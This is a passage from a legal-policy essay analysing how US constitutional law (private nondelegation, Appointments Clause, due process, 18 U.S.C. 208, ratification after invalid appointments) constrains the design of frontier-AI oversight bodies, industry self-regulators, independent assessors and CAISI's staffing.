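An AI regulator's lawyers can therefore expect a challenge however much control officials have over the body. If officials have little, a challenger will cite Duncan and argue that private people are governing. If they have a great deal, a challenger will cite Amtrak and argue that the body is part of the government and its directors lack valid appointments.

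| Body | Who founded it | Who chooses its board | How courts have treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak | Congress | Mostly the President | Governmental |
| Audit oversight board | Congress | The SEC | Governmental |
| Universal Service Administrative Company | Industry, at the FCC's direction | The FCC | Private |
| FINRA | Industry | Member firms and the existing board | Private |
| Horseracing Authority | Industry | Its own nominating committee | Private in the Fifth Circuit |

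The dilemma is less severe than it looks because the private nondelegation doctrine is mainly about who makes the decision, while *Lebron* is mainly about who founded the corporation and who appoints its directors. Congress can thus let the SEC approve every penalty an AI body proposes without letting it choose most of the board. Duncan's opinion supports this, since he thought it mattered little to the rulemaking question that the FTC does not appoint the Authority's directors.

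The separation is not perfect, because in the 2015 Amtrak case the Court also considered the government's control over the company's mission, daily operations and budget. An agency that told an AI body which models to inspect each week would come close to that kind of control. Requiring approval for particular coercive acts, such as a subpoena or an expulsion, is safer because the body still runs its own work.

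The riskiest design mixes government-appointed directors with industry-elected ones. Suppose a statute creates an AI safety corporation with nine directors, five chosen by the Secretary of Commerce and four elected by AI companies. The Secretary's five appointments would make the corporation governmental under *Lebron*. The four elected directors would then hold public power without having been appointed by a department head.

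Congress could instead treat the body as public and have the whole board properly appointed. The SEC counts as a department under *Free Enterprise Fund*, so its commissioners could appoint inferior officers to an AI board. The Secretary of Commerce could also appoint them. Board members could still earn more than ordinary government pay. When the Court decided that case in 2010, the audit board's chair earned $673,000 a year and its other members $547,000, and the board could recruit from private firms on similar terms. Fees on public companies funded most of its work.

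The audit board complicates Mark Thomas's case in Lawfare for an AI FINRA. His case rests partly on the claim that Congress gives freedom over pay and funding to industry bodies and never to agencies that regulate directly. The claim is literally true, since the audit board is not formally an agency. But the board inspects and punishes accounting firms under SEC supervision, and its members are validly appointed officers. A similar AI board could pay close to market rates without having to prove that it is private.

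The public route has drawbacks that the private route avoids. Constitutional limits on government searches, speech restrictions and unfair procedure would apply directly to the board. The SEC could also dismiss its members at will, which would end the independence that some supporters of an industry body hope for.

### Testing Thomas's design

Thomas's proposed SRO would probably count as private under *Lebron*, because the supervising agency could block an independent governor from joining the board but could not appoint anyone to it. This would be less certain if Congress chartered the corporation itself, because one of the *Lebron* factors would then favor treating it as part of the government. A safer bill would set conditions for recognition and let a corporation founded by industry apply.

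The difficult parts are the SRO's powers over its members.

| What the SRO would do | Main risk | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Write safety rules | Low if the agency can reject and rewrite them | The SEC's full powers over FINRA's rules |
| Demand records and access to models | Duncan treats this as enforcement that needs an official's approval | Agency approval of any demand that a developer contests |
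| Refuse to pass a model | The refusal blocks a release before any official decides | A quick decision by the agency |
| Fine a member | The fine may bind before the agency reviews it | An automatic suspension until the agency rules |
| Expel a member | *Alpine* already points against this | No expulsion without the agency's approval |

Refusals matter most because, under Thomas's proposal, no one could deploy a model that had not passed the SRO's evaluations. As under HISA, the agency could reverse the private body's decision only after it took effect. A refusal would block deployment until the agency reversed it, and the people who made it might include engineers on loan from rival companies.

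Opponents of industry regulators would object even to a well-supervised version. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the challengers in the Eighth Circuit case, argues that only the three branches of government may write binding rules, punish people for breaking them and judge their cases, so Congress cannot delegate these powers to a private body dominated by the industry. Current law is not that strict. The Supreme Court allows private bodies to help an agency as long as the agency makes the decisions, and the Fifth Circuit has upheld HISA's rulemaking on that basis. The objection is much stronger against an SRO whose penalties take effect before the government approves them.

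Congress could address most of these problems with a clause like the one below. It assumes that the SEC supervises the SRO, as in the plan Bloomberg reported in July.

> (a) The organization may investigate a member, but if the member refuses a request for records or access, only the Commission may compel it to comply.

A developer that cooperates deals only with the SRO, so the agency doesn't have to handle routine work. Duncan's opinion creates some risk even here, because HISA also relies on consent that people must give in order to work. A member of the SRO could argue that its cooperation was no more voluntary than a horse trainer's. But under the clause, nothing happens to a company for refusing until an official has looked at the request.

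> (b) A fine, an expulsion or a refusal to pass a model is a recommendation. It has no effect until the Commission adopts it, with or without changes.

This sentence follows the wording of the FCC case and goes beyond what *Alpine* required. It would be impractical in horseracing, where the FTC would have had to approve more than 3,000 rulings. Frontier AI has few developers and few major releases, so an agency could decide each serious case itself. The SEC would need enough technical staff to understand the recommendations, although the Supreme Court did not require the FCC to sometimes disagree with its administrator.

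> (c) The Commission shall decide on a recommendation within 30 days. If it does not, the developer may release the model, unless the Commission has extended the period by a written order that gives its reasons.

Under the clause, the model can be released if the Commission does nothing. This default is constitutionally safer, because if the model stayed blocked, the SRO's refusal would bind the developer by itself. A busy Commission might fail to act on a dangerous model, but it can prevent the release simply by signing an extension.

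> (d) The Commission may investigate any violation, enforce any rule of the organization, remove a governor for cause, and suspend or withdraw the organization's recognition.

Duncan found these powers in the securities law but not in HISA. The clause also gives the SRO no power to sue in federal court, so the Commission would decide whether to bring a case.

With these changes, the SRO would probably be constitutional under either the Fifth or the Sixth Circuit's view, and under *Alpine*. A ruling for Gulf Coast could still threaten it, but its governors would have a good argument that they lack the significant authority of an officer because they only make recommendations. Governors of an SRO whose refusals were final could not make that argument.

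The changes would give the SRO less independence from the President than Thomas wants. The Commission would make the final decision in each serious case, and since *Slaughter* the President can dismiss its members at will. The SRO would still choose its own staff, decide what to examine, draft the rules and publish its findings if the statute allowed it. Its independence would then depend mainly on how hard it is for an official to publicly reject a careful recommendation.

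## Keeping competitors from judging one another

An AI oversight panel can act unlawfully if some of its members stand to gain when a rival's model fails, even if they are validly appointed and closely supervised. The Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires federal decision-makers to be impartial, and the Fourteenth Amendment requires the same of state ones. The rule also covers government bodies, so Congress cannot avoid it by turning an industry regulator into a public agency.

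### The optometry cases

In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), a U.S. Supreme Court case, every member of Alabama's Board of Optometry belonged to a professional association that admitted only independent practitioners. In 1965 the association accused optometrists at Lee Optical of unprofessional conduct for working for a corporation, and asked the board to revoke their licenses. Two days later the board sued Lee Optical. After the board won in the state trial court in 1971, it scheduled hearings on the association's charges.

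The optometrists persuaded a federal court to stop the hearings. The court asked whether the board members' position would create a "possible temptation" for an average person acting as a judge, not whether the members were actually biased. Company employees made up about half of the state's optometrists, so the members might gain business by barring them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously agreed that this interest could disqualify the board. It sent the case back only because Alabama's highest court had since ruled that optometrists could work for corporations.

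Members of a profession may still help regulate it. The Texas attorney general concluded in *Opinion No. H-607* (1975) that the state could keep an optometry board on which self-employed practitioners held at least four of the six seats. But he doubted that such a board could always give an optometrist employed by a company a fair disciplinary hearing. In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the board's makeup. The optometrist who sued had a right to a fair hearing if the board brought charges against him, but it had not done so.

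By the same reasoning, engineers from competing developers may sit on a body that writes test methods, but should not decide whether a particular company's model passes. A developer could have a stronger claim than Lee Optical's employees did, because frontier AI has so few competitors that a delay to one model could quickly send customers to the others. According to ASWB's guide for licensing boards, *Can you see the conflict?*, the law presumes that board members are impartial, so the developer would still have to prove its claim.

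One member with a conflict of interest may be enough to invalidate a panel's decision. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court set aside a state court's ruling because one judge should have recused himself, whether or not his vote had decided the case. Agency panels may get more leeway than courts, but a careful agency would not rely on that.

### Amtrak and the freight railroads

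*Gibson* concerned judgments about individuals, but the D.C. Circuit's *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016) extended the limit on self-interest to a body that wrote general rules. Amtrak, which helped write the train-performance standards, competes with the freight railroads for time on the same tracks. Federal law also required Amtrak to maximize its revenue and allowed it to pay its officers more than the industry norm in years when it received no federal aid.

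The court relied on *Carter Coal*, the 1936 decision against letting coal producers regulate their competitors. The Federal Railroad Administration shared in the work, but the court still found the law unconstitutional because the agency could not overrule Amtrak. The court concluded that a corporation chartered by Congress may compete in a market or regulate it, but not both.

Courts treat strong opinions more leniently than financial interests. In 1979 the same court let a Federal Trade Commission member help write a rule on children's advertising after he had publicly called for one. It would have disqualified him only on clear and convincing evidence that his mind was closed. A researcher who has campaigned for strict limits on AI models could therefore probably help write the rules, even where a shareholder in an AI developer could not have the final say over them.

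In *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2018), the D.C. Circuit removed the arbitrator who could have settled deadlocks in Amtrak's favor, but let Amtrak keep arguing for its preferred standards. Judge David Tatel dissented because he read the 2016 decision as barring Amtrak from the process altogether. His reading has some support, since that decision suggested that government oversight would not have saved the 1935 coal law. But the majority's reading fits better with *Adkins*, where the Supreme Court let coal producers propose prices to a commission.

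An agency's final say is less likely to cure a biased decision about one company. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), an Ohio mayor decided traffic cases, and the fines paid for much of his village's budget. The Supreme Court held that the chance of a new trial before a neutral judge did not make up for the mayor's bias. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the Court was more lenient toward an official who proposed fines for child-labor violations, because a judge would decide any contested fine afresh. An AI panel that only makes recommendations is therefore much easier to defend than one whose refusals take effect at once.

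### Why the claim failed against the horseracing Authority

The horse owners' associations also argued that HISA let self-interested people regulate their competitors. They read *Carter Coal* as prohibiting this even if a regulator's interests only "may be" adverse, and pointed to the professions and past financial interests of several board and committee members. They added that HISA's conflict rules covered interests in racehorses but not in racetracks.

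Duncan rejected the claim for the Fifth Circuit in June 2026. The facial challenge failed because HISA bars many people with a stake in the industry from the Authority's board, including anyone with a financial interest in the horses the act covers, anyone who sells goods or services for them, and the immediate family of such people. The challenge to the actual members failed because the associations relied at trial only on the members' biographies, which might show that some were not truly independent of the industry but did not show what they stood to gain.

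A challenger who could document a member's shareholdings might have a stronger case. An AI regulator would also have less protection than the Authority if it followed Thomas's design, in which member developers elect the industry governors. FINRA requires its industry governors to be currently or recently associated with a member firm. If an AI body copied that rule, some governors would probably work for the developers whose rivals they judged.

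### Federal rules on conflicts and outside pay

Experts inside government also face a criminal statute, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (18 U.S.C. 208), which bars federal officers and employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or a company that has promised a future job also count. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is willful.

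The statute expressly covers special government employees, and taking part includes giving advice, making a recommendation or investigating. An expert who only advises can therefore fall outside the Appointments Clause but still commit a crime under the statute. Testing one company's model is clearly a particular matter, and a rule aimed at a small group, such as the developers of frontier models, can be one too.

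The official who appointed an expert can waive the ban in writing if the expert's interest is too small to be likely to affect her work. Regulations also exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares. For special government employees on advisory committees, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers* allows a waiver if the agency certifies that its need for the expert outweighs the potential conflict. That test suits a field with few experts, but a panel that gains binding power may no longer count as an advisory committee, which would make its members ineligible for this waiver.

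A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 209, bars federal employees from accepting outside pay for their government work and bars others from paying them for it. It does not apply to special government employees or to people who serve without federal pay. Regular employees may stay in a former employer's ordinary pension, insurance or stock plan.

The ban also does not cover money paid before the government job starts. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), Boeing had paid a total of $485,000 to five executives who were leaving for federal posts, to make up for the income they would lose. The Supreme Court held that the payments were lawful because the executives had not yet joined the government.

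The rule on outside pay does little to restrict the part-time experts at the center of most AI proposals. A developer can lawfully pay an engineer her full salary while she works 60 days a year for CAISI as a special government employee. Section 208 determines whether she may work on a rival's model.

### An engineer with unvested shares

Suppose CAISI asks such an engineer to test a competitor's unreleased model. Her own company has granted her $2 million of its shares, which vest over the next three years if she stays.

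The regulations disqualify her if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on one of her interests. The effect can be small, but it must be more than speculative. If delaying the rival's model raised her company's value by 0.5%, her shares would gain $10,000. She could argue that one test report rarely moves a company's value, but relying on that argument would be a serious risk when so few developers sell similar products.

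Giving up the shares would not be enough, since her employer's interest also counts against her. That interest would still count if she had left the company with a promise of her old job back.

Her appointing official would struggle to describe a $2 million stake as too small to matter. She can't get the waiver based on the agency's need because she works on a test team, not an advisory committee. Even a valid waiver would protect only her, and the rival would still have a right to an impartial decision. The rival's claim would be much weaker, though, if she only wrote a report and an official decided the question afresh.

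Archived guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, titled *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, notes that agencies often waive the conflict-of-interest ban for broad policy work while keeping the employee out of matters that involve specific parties. With such a waiver, an expert employed by an AI company could help design tests for all models and train the staff who run them, but she would stay out of evaluating any company's model, including her own company's.

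| How she serves | May her company keep paying her? | May she assess a rival's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Special government employee | Yes | Not without a waiver |
| Regular federal employee on leave from the company | Not for her federal work, though she may be able to stay in its stock plan | Not without a waiver |
| Defense Department talent exchange | Yes | Not without a waiver, and the exchange law also restricts what she may see |
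| Employee of a government contractor | Yes | The contract and procurement rules decide, because section 208 does not apply |
| On loan to a private regulator | Yes | The regulator's own rules decide, subject to due process |

### Boards and recusal in private bodies

Federal ethics statutes do not cover the staff of a private regulator, so Congress would have to write equivalent rules into the law that creates or recognizes the regulator.

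A common safeguard is a board on which independent members outnumber industry members. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, and it defines independent as having no material business relationship with an industry member. Thomas proposes a similar margin of two or three seats for an AI body. He would also require each new governor to win a majority of both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors.

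This structure protects best against industry members acting together, for example to weaken a safety rule. The margin is thin, because if two of FINRA's public governors sided with a united industry group, the industry would win 12 to 10. The structure protects less well when the question is whether one company's model should pass, because the company's competitors may vote against it.

Thomas counts rivalry as an advantage because members will want the body to scrutinize their competitors. That motive may help expose violations, but a similar motive disqualified the judges in *Gibson*. Under his proposal, a developer could appeal a contested decision to the full board, where governors elected by its rivals would help decide the case. It would be much safer to send that appeal to a panel of only independent governors.

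Recusal, in which a conflicted member steps aside, works well when conflicts are occasional, but in frontier AI they would be constant. On the nine-member panel with four members paid by AI companies, those four would have to sit out every vote on a model, because each model would belong to their employer or a competitor. The other five could still decide if the statute set the quorum at five or fewer. The company members would then contribute to general rules and methods, where their recent experience is most useful.

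### When developers choose their assessors

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, each large developer would hire its own independent verification organization (IVO). AI Frontiers objects that an IVO paid by the company it judges has a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment. That could work well for ordinary harm, but an insurer has less reason to worry about a catastrophe that would cost far more than it could pay.

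Supporters of IVOs reply that the arrangement separates roles that are now combined. In Fathom's account, the government sets the required outcomes, the developer builds the model and a licensed IVO tests it. A similar defense of the bill in Fortune (2026) compares IVOs to the outside auditors of public companies.

The audit comparison supports both sides. Public companies choose and pay their auditors, and investors still rely on the results. But after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress decided that the threat of losing clients and reputation was not enough. It required independent directors to hire the auditor, restricted the other services an auditor could sell to the same client, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms.

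The commentary *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* argues that the companies being audited should not fund AI audits. Thomas would fund his regulator through a charge on companies that sell computing power, partly to reduce any single developer's leverage. For IVOs, Congress could have all developers pay into a common fund and let an official assign assessors at random. A common fund alone would not be enough, because an IVO would still want developers to choose it again.

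There is good evidence that such changes can work. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat usually chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

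The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved alone. A smokestack reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Of the experiment's changes, rechecking may matter most for AI, which is another reason for CAISI to have staff who can repeat an IVO's tests.

Random assignment could also create a new conflict of interest if a developer were assigned an IVO that earns consulting fees from a competitor. A statute could address most of these conflicts together.

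> (a) No one may assess a particular model, vote on it or hear an appeal about it while working for a frontier developer, holding an agreement to return to one, or owning shares in one other than through a diversified fund. Anyone this rule bars may still help write testing methods that apply to all developers.

This goes further than section 208, because it also covers private bodies and allows no waiver. It would exclude most engineers now at the leading companies from individual assessments. A former employee who has sold her shares and has no agreement to return could take part.

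> (b) The Under Secretary shall assign each developer an IVO chosen at random from those with the necessary skills and capacity. A developer may object to an assignment for stated reasons, including the IVO's financial ties to a competitor.

The reference to skills matters because an IVO that is good at testing cyberattacks may know little about biology. If only two or three firms qualify, the same ones will keep returning to each developer, but neither the firm nor the developer will be able to choose the other.

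> (c) Developers shall pay for assessments through a common fund, and the Under Secretary shall pay the IVOs from it. Fines shall go to the Treasury.

The last sentence follows from *Ward*, since a regulator that depended on fines for its budget would have a reason to find violations.

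## Repairing an invalid appointment or delegation

A court may find a constitutional defect in an AI panel after developers have already changed or shelved models because of its decisions. Such a ruling rarely ends the program or voids all of the panel's decisions. Which decisions survive depends on the type of defect, who objected to it and when.

### Who can sue, and when

Under the reasoning in the horseracing case, a developer could sue as soon as a law required it to get a panel's certificate, without waiting for a penalty. The Authority argued that the horse owners' associations had sued too early, because it had not yet tried to enforce the Act against them. Duncan disagreed, because the members had already had to accept the Authority's rules and the Authority had threatened one of them with sanctions over a racetrack railing.

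However, disliking a rule does not count as an injury. Gulf Coast Racing also claimed that HISA forced Texas officials to run a federal program, but Duncan rejected that claim because the company had shown only that it preferred Texas's safety rules.

A developer whose application has been refused will often do better with a case-by-case challenge than a facial one. It has to prove only that the panel could not lawfully decide its application, and if it wins, it can ask the court to undo the refusal. A facial challenge is harder to win and mainly protects against future decisions.

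Many statutes make a company take its objections to the agency first and then to a federal appeals court. In *Axon Enterprise, Inc. v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let parties that object to how an agency is set up sue in federal district court without going through the agency first. Axon, which sells policing equipment, was fighting the FTC over Axon's purchase of its closest competitor. In a companion case, an SEC judge had ruled against an accountant, Michelle Cochran, and the SEC had ordered a new hearing because of *Lucia*. Cochran sued before the new hearing began. Both argued that the agencies' judges had too much protection against dismissal.

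The Court let both go straight to a federal trial court. It said that being subjected to an illegitimate proceeding is a "here-and-now injury", which an appeals court cannot undo once the proceeding is over. The claims also had little to do with the charges and lay outside the agencies' expertise. But the Court stressed that the expense and disruption of a long proceeding do not justify immediate review. A developer facing a revocation hearing could therefore sue at once over who appointed the panel, but would have to wait to complain that the panel misread a test result.

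*Axon* settled only which court may hear these claims, so a developer might still have to go through the hearing. In *Alpine*, the D.C. Circuit let FINRA's hearing continue, but in 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld orders that stopped labor board proceedings against SpaceX and two other companies.

### Objecting in time

The leading case on timing is the Supreme Court's *Ryder v. United States* (1995). A military court convicted Ryder, an enlisted Coast Guardsman, of drug offenses. The Transportation Department's general counsel had appointed two of the three judges who heard his appeal, both civilians, even though the general counsel does not head a department. Ryder objected while his case was still before those judges. A higher military court agreed that the appointments were invalid but let his conviction stand.

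That court relied on the de facto officer doctrine, which treats the acts of someone who appears to hold an office as valid even if a flaw in the appointment is discovered later. The doctrine is meant to prevent repeated lawsuits over old decisions. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to apply it to Ryder and ordered a new hearing before a properly appointed panel. It held that anyone who makes a "timely challenge" to the appointment of the officer deciding his case is entitled to a ruling and to any appropriate relief, since people would otherwise have little reason to object.

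In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), by contrast, the Court found that members of the Federal Election Commission lacked valid appointments but treated the commission's past acts as valid and gave Congress 30 days to fix the law. In *Ryder* the Court explained that the *Buckley* plaintiffs had sought a declaration and an injunction and had won both. It also noted that ruling for Ryder would affect only seven to ten other pending cases. A court might hesitate more before undoing hundreds of AI certificates, but *Ryder* leaves courts little room to turn away a developer that objected in its own case. The Court in *Ryder* did not decide whether the government could defend a decision by showing that the bad appointment made no difference.

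The timing of an objection is fairly flexible. Raymond Lucia first objected on appeal to the SEC, after its judge had ruled against him. In 2021 the Supreme Court let people seeking Social Security benefits object in federal court even though they had not objected before the agency's judges, according to the Congressional Research Service. But benefits hearings are informal and developers have lawyers, so a developer should object in its first filing.

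### What courts order

In *Lucia*, an SEC judge heard nine days of testimony and argument, imposed $300,000 in penalties and barred Lucia from the investment industry for life. The Supreme Court ordered a new hearing before a different official, even if the SEC had since given the first judge a valid appointment, because he could not be expected to approach the case as though he had never decided it. Justice Breyer thought the same judge could preside again. The majority replied that assigning a new judge gives people more reason to challenge invalid appointments.

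The SEC had other judges available, whereas an AI panel may have nobody left to rehear an application if all nine members voted on it. The Court suggested that a commission could presumably rehear its own case if a defect affected the whole commission and there was no substitute. An AI regulator could not count on that exception, because the Secretary of Commerce might be able to hear the case. A drafter could avoid the problem by having panel members sit in groups of three, leaving six who had not taken part in any given decision.

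After the Lucia ruling, the SEC immediately froze every pending proceeding before its judges and lifted the freeze two months later, on August 22, 2018, according to Business Law Today. Many other agencies ratified their judges' appointments and reassigned cases in which someone had objected in time.

A court can sometimes repair a statute through severance, which means striking the offending words and leaving the rest in force. In *Arthrex*, the Supreme Court severed the limit on reviewing patent judges' rulings. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Requires USPTO Director Discretion to Review PTAB Decisions*, Arthrex was not entitled to a new panel of judges because the judges' appointments were not the problem. The case went to the patent office's acting Director, who could decide whether to rehear it.

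The patent office had an interim review procedure ready eight days after the Supreme Court's Arthrex ruling, as O'Melveny's *USPTO Provides Guidance on Director Authority to Rehear IPR Patentability Decisions* (2021) describes. The acting Director then declined to rehear the case, so Arthrex lost its patent claims despite winning in the Supreme Court.

Severance works only if removing words fixes the defect, which is why Congress had to amend HISA. An AI statute that gave the Secretary no power to review a private body's decisions could also need an amendment.

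In *Free Enterprise Fund*, an accounting firm sued after the audit oversight board began investigating it. The Court struck down the board members' protection against dismissal, and the board kept inspecting and punishing accounting firms.

### Why a removal defect often changes nothing

*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) concerned the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2012 the agency agreed that the two companies would pay nearly all their profits to the Treasury. Shareholders sued to undo the deal, partly because the law let the President dismiss the agency's director only for cause. The Supreme Court held that this protection was unconstitutional but refused to void the deal, because the officials responsible for it were validly appointed and so had authority to act.

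The shareholders could still win relief by proving that the protection had harmed them. Paul, Weiss' summary, *Supreme Court Holds FHFA's Structure Is Unconstitutional*, gives the example of a President who had criticized the deal and said he would have dismissed the director if the law had let him. The Fifth Circuit has since asked challengers to show that the President wanted to remove the official and believed that the law prevented it, and that this wish was connected to the decision they are attacking. A President is unlikely to leave that kind of evidence about a single AI model.

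Gamboa (2025), in *Illegitimacy Here and Now*, argues that some lower courts have read *Collins* too broadly and made the burden of proof almost insurmountable. He thinks *Axon* supports a narrower reading, since the Court there recognized an injury in the proceeding itself, whatever its outcome. His argument is strongest when a company sues before a hearing, because the company isn't asking a court to undo anything, and weaker when the company already has an adverse decision, which puts it closer to the position of the shareholders in *Collins*.

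If Congress gave AI panel members protection against dismissal despite *Slaughter*, a developer would have good reason to sue early, because a suit brought after a refusal would probably win only the removal of the protection.

### Ratification

Agencies often try to save past decisions through ratification, in which an official with a valid appointment and power over the matter adopts what someone else did without authority. Ratifying a person's appointment is different from ratifying that person's decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have generally treated a ratified appointment as valid for the officer's later work, but people may still be able to challenge what the officer did before the ratification.

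The preventive care litigation involved both reappointment and ratification. In June 2023 the health secretary himself reappointed the members of the Preventive Services Task Force, which secured the validity of their future votes. For the vaccine committee and a health agency that sets coverage guidelines for women and children, he instead ratified their recommendations. The trial court in *Braidwood* accepted the ratification, but in 2024 the Fifth Circuit sent the question back to the trial judge, including whether the ratification met the requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision concerned only the Task Force, so it did not settle whether the ratification was valid.

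The FTC had a simpler task with the early horseracing rules, which it had approved before it had the power to question the Authority's policy choices. Congress gave it that power on December 29, 2022, and on January 3, 2023 the FTC issued an order ratifying its earlier approvals. It could not have ratified them before Congress acted, because an official can't ratify a decision that the law gives him no power to make. A challenger could still question how thoroughly the commissioners reconsidered the rules in five days.

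Ratification also has to come in time. In 1994 the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal that the Federal Election Commission had filed without the Solicitor General's required permission, because he gave his permission only after the filing deadline. If an AI statute automatically granted a certificate when no refusal was issued within 90 days, the Secretary might be unable to ratify an invalid refusal on day 200.

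It is less clear when ratification can replace a new hearing. After the Supreme Court struck down the job protection of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's director in 2020, an appeals court let a later director ratify the bureau's demand for information from a law firm. But that case involved an invalid limit on removal and a demand for information, whereas *Lucia* requires a new hearing when an invalidly appointed officer has decided a case. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Lucia* whether the SEC's general order ratifying its judges' appointments was valid. A careful Secretary would therefore appoint each panel member again by name and decide contested cases from scratch.

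Duncan's view of HISA's enforcement provisions suggests another limit, because an official who later adopts a fine does not undo a search that no official approved.

### Ten certificates after a ruling against the panel

Suppose a statute bars developers from releasing a frontier model without a certificate from a nine-member panel, which can also revoke certificates. The Secretary of Commerce may review every panel decision. The statute authorizes the Secretary to appoint the members, but he leaves the choice to the director of CAISI. Over a year, the panel refuses or revokes ten certificates. One developer then wins a case-by-case challenge, and the court holds that all nine appointments are invalid.

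| Decisions | What the developers did | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal | Brought the winning lawsuit | Falls |
| Two refusals and one revocation | Objected to the appointments and have appeals pending in court | Fall |
| Two revocations | Are still appealing to the Secretary and have not mentioned the appointments | Fall if the developers object now |
| Three refusals | Never objected, and the deadline to appeal has passed | Stand |
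| One revocation | Settled, changed the model and got a new certificate | Stands |

The judgment directly protects only the developer that sued. In *Braidwood*, the Fifth Circuit limited relief to the challengers, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sharply restricted orders that protect people who are not parties to the case. The five other developers whose decisions are likely to be set aside would need their own rulings, unless the Secretary reopened their cases voluntarily. He probably should reopen them, since he would otherwise have to defend five cases he expects to lose.

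The Secretary could safely ratify the other four decisions after reviewing the files and giving his reasons. He should also readopt any test methods that the panel made binding. Ratifying the six decisions that are set aside would be risky, so he should either hear those cases himself or appoint new members to do so. Reappointing the same nine members would help with future applications but not with these six, because those members have already judged them. The new decision-makers could probably still use CAISI's test results, since the staff who ran the tests did not need appointments as officers, but they should give no weight to the old panel's conclusions.

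A different defect would change these results. If the members had valid appointments but the statute barred the Secretary from reviewing their votes, a court would probably remove the bar and let him decide which of the contested cases to reopen, as in *Arthrex*. If the only defect were protection against dismissal, all ten decisions would probably stand under *Collins*. If a private body had made the decisions without agency review, the Secretary might have no power to adopt them until Congress amended the statute.

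In the meantime, developers whose certificates the panel revoked are better off than those it refused to certify. Once a court or the Secretary sets aside a revocation, the old certificate takes effect again and the developer may resume selling the model. A developer that wins against a refusal still has no certificate, so it may not release its model until someone validly approves it. It could ask the court to set a deadline for the new decision, or apply for a certificate for a newer model instead of waiting.

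The court could postpone the effect of its ruling, as the Supreme Court did for 30 days in *Buckley*, but neither the developers nor the government can count on that. If it doesn't, a revoked model that might be dangerous could be back on sale the same day. Congress could prevent this by letting the Secretary suspend such a model himself for up to 60 days while he reconsiders the case.

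## Getting scarce expertise while officials keep the final decision

Every safeguard for an AI panel, a private assessor or an industry regulator depends on an official who can overrule the experts. That power is of little use if nobody in the official's department understands the tests. The government had few people who understood them in 2026, and supporters of part-time and private experts cite the shortage as a reason to let those experts decide.

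### The shortage in 2026

The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the summer's bills use the older name. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million.

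The British institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the institute had more than three times CAISI's staff, so CAISI probably has about 30 people. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor resigned within months, and the head of its parent agency is now also CAISI's acting director.

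NIST requested $27 million for CAISI in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, enough to add 34 posts. Most of the technical posts would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year. All 34 salaries total just under $5 million, about what five engineers would cost at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each. With the increase, NIST would aim to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, instead of four and five. Even four would be a change, because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June.

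Most outside estimates of what CAISI needs are much higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in May that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. Obernolte told a House hearing in July that the right figure was probably close to $100 million, though his bill to write CAISI into law authorizes only $20 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the running costs of an enlarged center at $67 million to $155 million. These figures all come from people who want a bigger CAISI, but they are small sums for the federal government, which pays about $84 million for one F-35 fighter jet.

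Pay is a harder problem than the size of the budget. At the July hearing, White House science director Michael Kratsios said that people who can test models could easily make more money in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. Thomas's $1 million is a rough benchmark, but even half of it would be more than double that. CAISI also requires employees to be US citizens and work in person, which further shrinks the pool of candidates.

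Some people accept the pay cut. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, is CAISI's head of AI safety. But a center can't count on many people doing the same.

Reviewers also have little time. Under the President's June order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, and Google has proposed a review of the same length. Thirty days is about 22 working days, or 176 hours per person. If reviewing a model takes 600 hours of expert work, four people have to spend most of the month on it. If three developers submit models at once, the government needs eleven people.

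An agency that is short of staff can lose power by missing deadlines. Under the framework that OpenAI published in June, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model, but the developer could release the model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that the requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed.

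More staff would not solve everything. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 days before the government forced it offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision. According to Transformer, the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI's staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Accountable officials kept the final decision in the Fable case, but they had no duty to hear their own experts first.

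### Whether need excuses a constitutional defect

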